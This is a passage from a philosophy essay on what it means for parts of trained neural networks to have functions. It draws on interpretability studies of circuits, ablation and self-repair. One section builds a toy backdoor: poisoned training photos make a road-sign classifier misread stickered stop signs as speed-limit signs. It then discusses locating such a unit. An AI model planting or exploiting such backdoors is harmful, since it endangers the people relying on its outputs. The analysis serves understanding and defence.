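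Williams accepts that historical functions pass both tests. His case against them depends on the remaining test, relevance to what interpretability researchers want to explain. These researchers look inside models to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. Williams thinks these goals concern the tasks we now use models for, and that the roles training stabilised may be different.

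He is right that a company trying to improve its chatbot doesn't mainly want to know about the past. But a component's history can help predict failures. If researchers know that training shaped a unit in the cow classifier to detect grass, they can predict trouble with cows on a beach before anyone uses the classifier there. A full description of what the unit responds to would let them predict this too, but researchers seldom have one, and the training data may be easier to examine.

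The choice between the accounts also affects what a model's states are about. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) applies the historical test to language models and concludes that features inside a model trained only to predict text represent facts about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. On Williams's account, a company could change what a model's states represent by using the same model for a new task. If people use it to answer questions about chemistry, and a state helps by carrying information about uranium, the state can represent uranium. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the state would also need the right history.

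### When a part stops contributing

Williams's definition makes malfunction hard to explain. On this definition, a component has the function of doing F if it contributes by doing F. Suppose that damage stops an induction head from copying. The head no longer contributes by copying, so copying is no longer its function, and its failure to copy can't count as a malfunction. Boorse's account of the heart had the same result.

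Williams says that a component malfunctions if it doesn't make its "characteristic contribution". This helps only if "characteristic" refers to something other than what the damaged head does now. It could mean what the head did last week, but then the account needs a history after all, though one of use rather than training. It could also mean what the same head does in undamaged copies of the model, but some models have no copies. Kroes's broken television doesn't raise this problem because its manufacturer made it to be a television, whereas nobody made the head to be an induction head.

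We also can't tell from the standard for the whole system which part is at fault. A company's intention to build a good text predictor doesn't settle whether the induction head malfunctions at "Mrs Potter", because the head's job could still be either to continue patterns or to predict the next token.

### A weight that helps in the factory and hurts at home

A system with just two weights shows how the historical account and the deployment account can disagree. Imagine a device that reports the temperature of a living room. It has two sensors, whose readings are *x*₁ and *x*₂, and it reports

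*ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The right answer is *y* = *x*₁, because the first sensor is always in the living room and always accurate. We measure each reading from its own average and scale it so that its variance is 1. The loss is half the average squared error:

*L* = ½E[(*y* − *ŷ*)²]

In the factory, both sensors are in the same room, so *x*₂ = *x*₁ and the loss is ½(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)². The device can't tell the sensors apart. If the weights start at zero and gradient descent takes very small steps, they grow together:

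d*w*₁/d*t* = d*w*₂/d*t* = 1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂ = exp(−2*t*)

Both end at 0.5, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. To find how much of that fall each weight earned, we square its rate of change and add up the result over the whole of training:

∫ exp(−4*t*) d*t* = 0.25

So the weights get equal credit. If an engineer in the factory now ablates *w*₂, the device reports only half of each departure from the average temperature, and the loss rises from 0 to ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

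A customer buys the device and puts the second sensor in a greenhouse, where the temperature varies independently of the temperature in the living room. The error is now 0.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂. Its average square is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the loss is 0.25. If we ablate *w*₂, the error is 0.5*x*₁ and the loss falls to 0.125. The results for both places, including what happens if we ablate *w*₁ instead, are:

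| Position of the second sensor | Loss with both weights | Loss without *w*₂ | Loss without *w*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (factory) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Greenhouse (customer) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

On the historical account, *w*₂ has the function of passing on the temperature of the living room. Except for its first step away from zero, it grew to 0.5 because doing this reduced the error in training. It keeps this function in the customer's house, though it no longer performs it there. The weight isn't damaged, since it still multiplies its input by 0.5. A defender of the historical account would probably compare it to an eye in the dark, which is still for seeing but lacks the light it needs.

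The deployment account starts from the device's purpose, which is still to report the temperature of the living room. In the customer's house, *w*₁ contributes to this purpose. *w*₂ doesn't, because the device works better without it, so *w*₂ has no deployment function there. Whether *w*₂ is malfunctioning again depends on what counts as its characteristic contribution. If that is what it did in the factory, it is malfunctioning, but then the standard comes from its past. If that is what it does in this house, it isn't malfunctioning, because there is no contribution it fails to make.

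The deployment account is more useful to an engineer repairing the device, because she can use it to find the harmful weight. She can then remove that weight or retrain the device in the house, which would take *w*₂ to 0 and *w*₁ to 1. But if the customer asks why the device has a weight that makes it perform worse, she has to tell him what happened in the factory.

### Functions that change while the weights stay the same

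Few customers will have a second room that is exactly as warm as the living room or completely independent of it. If the correlation between the two readings is *ρ*, the loss is

*L* = 0.25(1 − *ρ*)

with both weights, and 0.125 without *w*₂. The second weight therefore helps only if *ρ* is greater than 0.5. In a house where the second sensor is in the hall and *ρ* is 0.9, the loss is 0.025 and *w*₂ is very useful. If the customer moves the sensor to an attic where *ρ* is 0.2, the loss rises to 0.2 and *w*₂ does harm. On the deployment account, carrying a sensor upstairs has taken away the weight's function, although the weight is still 0.5 and everyone wants the same thing from the device as before.

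We treat a designed part as keeping its function wherever it is used. Snow chains are still for gripping snow if someone drives into a desert with them on, because their designer's intention was about the chains themselves. Nobody had an intention of that kind about *w*₂, so its function has to change when its contribution does. A defender could average the loss over all the places where people use the device. If half the customers choose the hall and half the attic, the average loss is 0.1125 with *w*₂ and 0.125 without it, so the weight would have a function in both places, although it only does harm in the attics. Averaging is a reasonable way to make functions more stable, but they would then depend on who else had bought the device.

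One advantage of tying functions to use is that the components of a trained network and its accidental twin, Swamp LLM, have the same deployment functions if engineers put both to the same use. People who found it hard to believe that only one of the two could have a malfunctioning part may prefer this. The disadvantage is that two copies of one trained model, with the same weights and history, can have parts with different functions because two companies sell them for different purposes.

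### Whose purposes count?

Designers, deployers and users may want different things from the same model. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot that is meant to refuse to help anyone make a weapon, and a customer asks it for that help. A component that recognises such requests and leads the model to refuse them contributes to what the company wants but obstructs the customer. Williams's definition mentions designing, deploying and using without ranking them.

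One solution is to say whose purposes we mean. Kroes points out that a theory can make functions relative to, for example, a group of users or a social practice. The component then has the function of recognising dangerous requests relative to the company's purposes but not the customer's, and there is no contradiction. But then the component is supposed to do something only relative to somebody's purposes. If a lecturer uses a model to show students how language models go wrong, its induction head has the function, relative to the lecturer's purposes, of producing the error at "Mrs Potter", much as it could on Cummins's account. Williams's account is still narrower than Cummins's, because someone has to want the result and not just want to explain it, but with enough users the difference may be small.

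A defender could count only established uses, as we do when we say that a coin is for paying even while someone is driving a screw with it. This would probably exclude the lecturer, but it wouldn't settle the matter when two large groups use a model in incompatible ways, or when a model is too new to have established uses. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme that includes Williams, lists four research questions, one of which is how the intentions of designers and users shape the functions of components.

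General-purpose models raise a further problem, because people use them for translation, programming, homework and much else. If we treat each use separately, an induction head may have thousands of functions, some of which conflict. If we say the model is for helping people with whatever they ask, it is hard to know how to test whether a component contributes to that. Enni and Assent think that even "detecting objects in images" may be too vague an objective to guide design, because it doesn't specify which objects, which images or what the detection is for. They also note that a project's objective often changes during the work. A researcher can replace the vague purpose with a particular test of performance, but the choice of test then partly determines which functions the components have.

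### Lucky contributions

A component may also contribute by luck. If a unit's output is close to random and once tips a classifier towards the right answer, nobody would say the unit was for that. The word "characteristic" can exclude this case, because the unit doesn't contribute regularly.

A part's regular contributions can also be lucky. The grass detector helps users identify cows as long as all their cows stand on grass, so on Williams's account detecting grass is its deployment function. Enni and Assent would call this a model out of line with its developers' intentions, because it relies on a spurious correlation. Williams could respond by specifying the system's purpose more fully. If the engineers want a classifier that recognises cows by looking at the cows, the grass detector doesn't contribute to that, however many photographs it helps to label correctly. This response requires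 the engineers to have an intention about how the model should work as well as what it should achieve, though they still don't need to know anything about the unit.

The edge detector whose random weights the engineers froze is the clearest case. It helps the classifier do what people want, so it seems right to say that it has the deployment function of detecting edges. If the unit were damaged, an engineer would have a reason to repair it because of what people want from the classifier. But its deployment function doesn't explain why it has its weights, just as the function of the minerals in Roman concrete doesn't explain why they are there. The minerals would have formed in the same way if the builders had wanted the concrete to crumble.

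Williams's three tests don't include explaining why a part is present, so this isn't a failure by his own standards. But it means his account supports only part of what people may mean when they say that a component is for something. If a company keeps a model in service because it translates well, the translation head's contribution helps explain why that head is still running. It doesn't explain how the head came to have weights that translate, because training had fixed those before the company made its choice.

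## Can the word "function" be kept without any purpose?

Interpretability researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by claiming less. They could say only that an induction head contributes to predicting repeated text and call that contribution its function, which is all a function is on Cummins's account. This claim doesn't commit them to any view about why the head exists or what it is supposed to do, so they don't need a record of training or a theory of what the engineers intended.

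Several philosophers who write about explanation in AI take roughly this option. They borrow it from the "new mechanists" in philosophy of science, who think that we usually explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what each part does, and how the parts fit together.

### Taking a network apart

A researcher who follows this approach first chooses something to explain, such as a network's ability to detect curves in photographs. According to Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), the researcher then breaks the ability down into simpler operations and looks for the parts of the network that carry out each one. If she can, she also puts the parts back together in a working model.

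Rabiza's main example is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of an image classifier called InceptionV1. Some neurons in its fifth convolutional layer respond to curves. The researchers sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections between them back to the input. The early neurons include Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle. Later neurons combine these responses into lines, and then into curves. To test this analysis, they set the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce the families and their connections. The handmade curve detectors responded to artificial test images much as the trained ones did.

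That is strong evidence about how the network detects curves. It doesn't show why the trained detectors are there, since the handmade ones work the same way but have a different history. On Cummins's account, the two sets have the same functions.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner 2024) describes the same kind of analysis for language models. It treats the network as a graph whose points are heads or neurons and whose lines are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that implements "some specific behavior or functionality of interest". One way to find a circuit is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activity of every component. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", to which the model normally answers "Berlin". Finally, she repeats the second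 run but replaces one component's activity with the activity stored from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that helps decide the answer.

Millière and Buckner insist on interventions like this because a network can contain information it doesn't use. If you throw block letters into a pond, someone with good enough equipment might work out from the ripples which word they spelled, but the pond doesn't use the word. So the modest option does exclude some claims about function. A researcher who can decode a fact from a component's activity hasn't yet shown that the component affects the model's answers.

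No step in these analyses refers to a purpose. Rabiza introduces one later, when he defends treating networks as mechanisms. He calls them "teleofunctional mechanisms", meaning that they have the purpose of computing. But this purpose belongs to the whole system, which people designed to compute, and the analysis of the curve detectors does not depend on it.

### Choosing what to explain

The functions that such an analysis finds depend on the capacity the researcher chose at the start. Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* combines Cummins's account with the theory of mechanisms, so that a part's function is its place in the organised activity that produces some capacity. Neither account determines which capacity is the right one to analyse. According to *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009), Craver thinks that the choice depends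 on background assumptions from outside the theory. A physiologist will probably start from the circulation of the blood. Someone who studies how doctors diagnose heart disease might start from heart sounds, and would then find that making those sounds is one of the heart's functions.

Functions are still matters of fact on this view. Ratti and Germain's *A Relic of Design* quotes Craver as saying that what is relevant varies with the context, but that its relevance in a given context is "as objective a fact about the world as any other". A researcher may choose to explain how a model continues repeated text, but an ablation can still show that she is wrong about which heads contribute.

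However, the choice may also affect the levels of a mechanism, such as neurons inside circuits and circuits inside networks. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues against Craver that if functions depend on a point of view, then so do these levels, because we use functions to pick out a mechanism and its parts. That would be a bigger problem for networks than for animals, since there is no settled way of dividing a network into parts. Two researchers who start from different capacities might not be talking about the same components. Weber (2026) is more optimistic in *Causal Role Theories*. He thinks a version of Cummins's account can treat biological functions as objective features of organisms if we rethink how they depend on our interests.

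### The yellow sticker

Critics complain that Cummins's account leaves no room for malfunction and gives functions to too many things. In a hurricane, for example, many small movements of air produce one large, ordered pattern. Mossio and colleagues point out that a hurricane therefore seems to meet Cummins's conditions, although nobody thinks its parts have functions.

Both problems are easy to see in a network with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that a particular trigger sets off. For example, an attacker might slip photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker into the training set of an image classifier that reads road signs, and label those photographs "speed limit".

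In a simplified version of the trained network, unit *r* outputs 1 if the photograph contains a red octagon, unit *y* outputs 1 if it contains a patch of yellow, and unit *n* outputs 1 if the sign shows a number. Otherwise they output 0. A fourth unit combines two of these:

*t* = max(0, *r* + *y* − 1)

So *t* is 1 only when the photograph contains both a red octagon and some yellow. The network gives "stop" a score of 3*r*, "warning" a score of 2*y*, and "speed limit" a score of 3*n* + 4*t*, and it outputs the answer with the highest score.

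| Photograph | Stop | Warning | Speed limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop sign | 3 | 0 | 0 | Stop |
| Yellow warning sign | 0 | 2 | 0 | Warning |
| Stop sign with yellow sticker | 3 | 2 | 4 | Speed limit |

If a researcher ablates *y* by setting it to 0, the network reads the stop sign with the sticker correctly, but all its scores for the warning sign become 0. So *y* contributes to both a useful answer and a dangerous one, in each case by detecting yellow. On the causal-role account, *y* has one function relative to the network's ability to recognise warning signs and another relative to its tendency to misread stop signs, and neither is more truly its function. The unit *t* also has a function on this account, even though it contributes only to the dangerous answer.

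If a fault in one car's computer fixes *y* at 0, the unit loses both functions but isn't malfunctioning. The driver will probably say that it is, because the car no longer recognises warning signs.

Counting harmful contributions as functions helps a researcher who is hunting for backdoors. She wants to know which parts produce the dangerous answer, much as a pathologist wants to know how a part of the body contributes to a disease. An account that recognised only useful contributions would leave out *t*.

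The historical accounts don't obviously deal with *t* any better. Like the grass detector in the cow classifier, *t* has its weights because what it does lowered the training loss. So if training confers functions, *t*'s function is to misread stop signs that have stickers on them. A fault that disabled *t* would then be a malfunction, even though the car's owner should welcome it.

Some defenders of the modest option accept its drawbacks. According to Mossio and colleagues, Paul Davies argues that a theory of function doesn't need to separate proper functions from accidental contributions. They reply that this conflicts with how both scientists and ordinary speakers use the word. They're right about the usage, but researchers often give an everyday word a narrower technical meaning. How much of a problem this causes here depends on whether readers will notice the narrower meaning.

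### Normal for what?

Malfunction is harder to give up, because people who repair systems need some such idea. One substitute for a purpose is a statistical norm. Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a proposal of this kind, which Brandon Conley made in 2023. On Conley's view, a part malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. A failing heart still has the function of pumping because hearts in general pump.

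This works well for the car with the faulty computer. In every other copy of the classifier, *y* detects yellow, so a *y* stuck at 0 counts as malfunctioning. But every copy also contains the backdoor, so it is normal for *t* to make the network misread stop signs. If one owner finds *t* and disables it, his copy becomes the abnormal one, and his *t* counts as malfunctioning.

We could widen the comparison to include classifiers that other engineers trained on untampered photographs. Those would contain nothing like *t*, so we could call *t* abnormal. But then we have to decide which unit in one network corresponds to which in another. We can't match units by position, because the random starting weights affect what each unit ends up doing. If we match them by what they do instead, Davies's problem about hearts that cannot pump recurs, because a unit that failed to detect yellow would not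 count as a counterpart of *y*.

One could also compare a unit's behaviour on one input with its behaviour on others. A researcher might well find it suspicious that the unit *t* outputs 0 for almost every photograph, but a unit that recognised an uncommon sign, such as one for falling rocks, would also output 0 for almost all of them.

A statistical norm may also need some history. Ratti and Germain report an argument by Garson that we can make sense of dysfunction only by looking at what is typical over a period that extends into the past. Suppose a bad software update disables *y* in every car overnight. By morning, *y* typically does nothing, so no car has a malfunctioning *y* unless we include yesterday's cars in the comparison. This kind of history is much less demanding than the kind selected-effects theorists require, because it covers only what the parts used to do, not why they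 are there.

### Should we drop the word?

Ratti and Germain think that biologists should give up the word "function". They argue that physiologists began to talk about functions when people believed that organisms had a designer, and carried on in much the same way after Darwin. A widely used medical textbook still explains the "purpose" of various reflexes. In their view, the selected-effects account is a late attempt to justify this habit, and it doesn't fit what physiologists say. For example, flat feet may have given men an advantage in the first half of the twentieth century by exempting them from military service, but no physiologist would conclude that flat feet have a function.

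They also doubt that selected effects explain why a trait is there. Counting only recent selection was the remedy for the cavefish's cyst, but it means that a trait's function no longer explains the trait, because the trait would have been quite different without the earlier pressures.

Ratti and Germain's main example of the harm the word "function" can do is the ENCODE project, a large effort to map the parts of human DNA that regulate genes. In 2012 the project reported that potential "functional elements" covered 80.4 per cent of the genome. It had identified them by biochemical signs, such as the chemical state of the DNA and the proteins around it. Newspapers announced that most human DNA wasn't junk. But most estimates of the share of the genome that selection has preserved are around 8 or 9 per cent, and several biologists accused the project of using the wrong notion of function.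 Ratti and Germain think that ENCODE was looking for something closer to Cummins's functions, and that its results had hardly any bearing on how much DNA is junk.

The same thing could happen in interpretability. A researcher might report that 80 per cent of a model's heads have a function, meaning that ablating any one of them changes some output. Many readers would take this to mean that training had put those heads there to do something.

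Ratti and Germain propose that biologists say exactly what they mean instead, using four notions that they take from Arno Wouters. For the unit *y*, these would be:

- its activity, which is detecting yellow;
- its roles, in recognising warning signs and in misreading stop signs;
- the advantage of having it, compared with a network that lacks it;
- whatever past effects led training to give it its weights.

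A researcher who used these terms would lose very little, and nobody could mistake a claim about a role for a claim about training. But interpretability papers already use "function" constantly, so changing the vocabulary would be difficult in practice.

Karen Neander took the opposite view, that the teleological notion of function is used mainly in physiology, not evolutionary biology, and that physiologists couldn't do their work without it. According to Ratti and Germain, she pointed out that physiologists aim to describe how kinds of complex systems work. Individual bodies differ in too many ways for anyone to describe them all, so a physiologist describes a normal system, which for Neander is one whose parts do what they were selected for. If she is right, the analysis of causal roles can't replace the notion of normal function, because the analysis already relies on that notion.

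I don't think this argument carries over to a single trained network. Researchers have all of its weights, and an intact copy is exactly like the original, so they can describe that network without first deciding which specimens are normal. Neander's point has more force when they generalise. A description of how induction heads work in language models leaves out the many ways real heads copy badly or do other jobs. But researchers can decide what to leave out based on the capacity they want to explain. If they want to explain how models continue repeated text, they can ignore what a head does for translation, and they don't need to know what training favoured. This reply is less convincing in physiology, because physiologists mostly choose to explain the capacities of a healthy body, and "healthy" may already contain the norm.

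### Goals without a history

Dong and Piccinini want to keep normal functions and malfunctions without requiring a history of selection. On their account, a part's function is its regular contribution to one of the organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar, the new trait has a function immediately. The heat a neuron gives off has no function, because it doesn't contribute to any of these goals. Lucky contributions don't count. Dong and Piccinini imagine someone whose headache sends him out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys his office. The headache saves his life, but that isn't its function, because headaches don't regularly save lives.

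On this account, a part malfunctions if it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion slows during hard exercise because the muscles need the blood, so slow digestion isn't a malfunction then, though it might be after a meal.

A language model has none of these goals. Organisms have to pursue them to continue existing, whereas a file of weights will last just as long if the model predicts badly. Dong and Piccinini say their account also covers tools. But a tool contributes to the goals of its users, so if we apply this to networks, the functions we get are again deployment functions.

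Perhaps a network could have goals in a less demanding sense. Older versions of the account said that a system has a goal if it corrects deviations from some state, as a thermostat does. A network in training seems to qualify. Take a single weight *w* whose loss is ½(*w* − 1)². In very small steps, gradient descent gives

d*w*/d*t* = 1 − *w*

If someone pushes the weight from 1 down to 0.8, training brings it back towards 1, halving the gap about every 0.69 units of time. A marble rolling slowly to the bottom of a bowl of honey obeys an equation of the same form, but it doesn't have a goal. Mossio and colleagues cite Mark Bedau for the general objection that the older definition can't distinguish pursuing a goal from settling into equilibrium. The network also stops correcting the weight when training ends, so if someone pushes it to 0.8 after that, it stays there.

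Systems that learn from rewards are a more promising case. If Butlin is right that they can have goals, a component's function could be to contribute to the system's own goals. But Butlin derives these goals from the history of training, so a defender who relied on them would bring back the kind of history that Dong and Piccinini wanted to avoid.

### A candle flame and a pair of weights

Mossio and colleagues try to explain both why a part is there and what it is supposed to do by looking only at how the present system is organised. On their account, a part of a system has a function if it meets three conditions:

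- it helps to maintain the system's organisation;
- that organisation produces and maintains the part;
- the system produces distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

A heart meets all of these conditions. A candle flame maintains itself, because its heat vaporises the wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, but it has no separate parts with different jobs. Oxygen is useful to an animal but has no function in it, because the animal doesn't make the oxygen. A damaged heart is dysfunctional if the body still maintains it but it no longer does its share to maintain the body.

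A finished network doesn't maintain itself, so it fails the second condition. Mossio and colleagues suggest in a footnote that artefacts may differ from living things in this way, because an artefact doesn't depend on its maker to last. But they leave open the possibility that something non-living could, in principle, meet their conditions.

A network comes closer to meeting them while engineers are training it with weight decay. With error *e* and decay strength *λ*, the weights *u* and *v* of the surviving pathway in the two-pathway model change at the rates

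d*u*/d*t* = *ve* − *λu*

d*v*/d*t* = *ue* − *λv*

Each weight depends on the other to grow. If someone holds *v* at zero once the weights have settled, the term that supports *u* disappears, and with *λ* at 0.01, *u* halves about every 69 units of time. So each weight is there partly because of the other, much as the heart and lungs keep each other working.

However, these weights do nothing to keep the training going. A flame draws in its own oxygen, but engineers supply the computer, the electricity and the data, and the updates would continue even if the network never improved. Mossio and colleagues allow a self-maintaining system to depend on its surroundings, but require it to help maintain some of the outside conditions it needs. Even if we relaxed that requirement, *u* and *v* would have functions only during training. Once the engineers save the finished weights, *u* lasts without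 *v*, so the parts of the models that people use would have no functions.

We might look for a larger system that includes the network. A company keeps a chatbot running because the chatbot earns money, which helps keep the company running. Mossio and colleagues accept functions that depend on social arrangements like this. They think supporting spectacles could be a secondary function of the nose, and that the heart's sound could have one in a society whose doctors listen to hearts. If a company counts as a self-maintaining system, a chatbot's components might have functions in it. But those functions would depend on what the company needs, which is close to saying that they depend on the purposes of designers and users.

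### The design stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are entitled to talk about a thing's purposes when we can successfully predict its behaviour by assuming that it has a design and will work as designed. He called this way of predicting the design stance. His justification requires neither a history of selection nor a system with goals of its own. I can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. To predict this from physics alone, which Dennett called the physical stance, I would have to know exactly what was inside and do a great deal of calculation.

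The same assumption is useful with networks. Someone who supposes that an induction head is for continuing repeated patterns can predict what it will do with a new string of tokens without multiplying any matrices. Ratti and Germain could accept this much, since they agree that it often helps biologists to think of organisms as if someone had designed them, provided that nobody takes the comparison literally.

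The design stance is less helpful when a system doesn't work as we suppose. If we assume that the classifier is for reading road signs, we will wrongly predict that it reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker as "stop", and the assumption gives us no reason to look for *t*. To find out what happened, we have to trace what each unit contributes, so here we use the purpose-free analysis to correct our assumption about purpose. Once we know about the attacker, we can take the design stance again, say that *t* is for misreading stop signs, and predict *t*'s behaviour correctly.

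Dennett's approach also doesn't explain why the predictions succeed. An alarm clock rings on time because somebody designed it to, and a heart pumps reliably because of natural selection, but the design stance works equally well whatever the explanation is. Only one of the two edge-detecting units described earlier has its weights because it detected edges, but we can predict both equally well by assuming that each is for detecting edges.

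## What experiments could show that a part exists because of what it does?

To find out which of the two edge-detecting units is there because it detects edges, researchers have to change what training rewards and check whether each unit still forms and lasts. No test of the finished networks will show this.

Most interpretability experiments remove something from a finished network. They can support the weaker claim that a component contributes to a task, but even this takes more care than one might expect.

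### The missing kidney

A part can do important work even if removing it does little harm. A donated kidney was filtering blood before its removal, but donors usually stay healthy because the remaining kidney then filters more. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights.

The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer if nothing later in the network reacts. Its total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers swap in the layer's output from another prompt and let the later layers react.

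The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although we would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may also rely on the missing output. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. Some later blocks of neurons that normally lower the preferred answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so a researcher who measured only the total effect would badly underestimate a layer's contribution.

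Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. They found it in several families of models, but it was partial and varied a great deal from one token to the next. Sometimes the model even did better without the head. They also found that some of the repair doesn't involve any component taking over. Before a model reads off its answer, it divides the sum of its components' outputs by a number proportional to the size of that sum. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If *r* is the old divisor over the new one, *ℓ* is the original score of the correct token and *d* is the change in the head's direct effect, then

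change in score = (*r* − 1)*ℓ* + *rd*

Suppose *ℓ* is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and *r* is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda think this rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of the repair. Engineers include the rescaling to keep training stable, so replacing lost heads is not its purpose.

It isn't clear why the rest of the repair happens. Nobody removes layers from a model in ordinary use, so McGrath and colleagues say the ability to compensate looks like a waste of weights. Kevin Wang and others had found backup heads in GPT-2 in 2022 and suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which favors networks that have spares. But the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout. They conjecture instead that gradient descent sometimes breaks a component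 by accident, and that spares help the network recover. If so, the spares exist because of a benefit they had in training and no longer have, and ablating parts of the finished model couldn't reveal that.

Some repair may also be a by-product of something networks do all the time. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers added averaged about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite directions. A layer also cancels more when the previous layer has added more. If a researcher removed the previous layer, the next one would have less to cancel, which could look like repair even if no part of the network was a spare.

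Patrawala and colleagues also examined saved copies of the model OLMo 7B from different stages of training. They saw no consistent cancelling 5 per cent of the way through, but it was visible by 21 per cent and then grew stronger despite weight decay. This shows that the cancelling comes from training and not from the architecture alone. However, a side effect of something useful would also appear during training and could survive weight decay, so these results don't show that the cancelling is there because it helps.

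### Eighty-five circuits for one small job

Even when researchers can test every part of a network, they may not be able to settle what each part does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every circuit in the network separately, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logical operations to the neurons, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

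Even a single neuron can be read as computing more than one function. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, so that it outputs 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count any output above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only outputs above 1.5 as "on", it computes AND. Nothing in the neuron's own activity favours either reading, so the claim that it is for OR has the same support as the claim that it is for AND.

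The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that had to compute several operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations. This roughly fits the contravariance principle, since a harder task leaves less freedom, but no network in the study had only one interpretation of its circuits.

These are toy networks, but researchers have found the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom gave a ticket to", where the answer is "Anna". The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do this alone, then searched again with a penalty for choosing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Each set got every sentence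 right with all other connections set to zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task at once in the intact model, unlike a spare that starts working only after damage. One of their results is a reason for some caution. When they removed only the first set, 1,193 of the second set's connections remained, but accuracy was only about 46 per cent. The search favoured sets whose removal does damage. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal or the rest of the network interferes. In both cases, the second set's perfect score when run alone doesn't show what it contributes when the whole network is running.

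The search method can also create differences between circuits that have nothing to do with the network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later has to continue A B C. The circuits looked different when extracted with rare tokens than with common ones. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of token also helped with the other kinds. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance.

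Makou and colleagues compare the extra connections to spandrels because they are by-products of how the search selects connections. The comparison is good, although these by-products come from the researchers' method, not the network's training. Someone who had extracted a single circuit from rare tokens might have wrongly claimed that its extra connections were for copying rare words.

### The right control

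Researchers usually compare an ablation with the removal of randomly chosen parts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that this comparison can be misleading. He asked a small language model to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero hardly changed it. But the lead also barely changed when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries. These neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model relied on that steady signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons held knowledge about particular capitals.

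A different task gave better evidence of content. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, "Scar". He copied the values of 12 neurons from a run in which the model answered only the first step. In most cases the model then preferred the first step's answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. So even a well-controlled experiment may show that a group of neurons is enough to produce an effect without showing that any one of them is necessary.

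Experiments can also compare a task's circuit with the circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from large components recur across examples of a task, but consist of largely the same blocks of neurons for other tasks too. Circuits built from single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. If a block of neurons belongs to the circuit for every task, its presence in one of them is a poor reason to say that it is for that task.

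These results undermine the inference from "this circuit can do the task" to "this is the part of the network that training shaped to do the task". They don't refute Cummins's account, which never required a capacity to have only one correct analysis. They also allow two components to have the same purpose, as an animal's two kidneys do.

### Training with and without faces

Researchers can investigate that step by changing the task and training again. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained some networks to recognise faces, some to recognise objects and some to do both. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other. Those trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their architecture favoured this.

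The separation wasn't complete. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages used general visual machinery and only the final ones relied on parts dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, concluded that people have a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". In a later talk, Dobs reported that networks separated less when the second task was recognising food or cars, for which the human brain doesn't seem to have specialised in the same way. This makes it less likely that any two visual tasks would have produced the same result.

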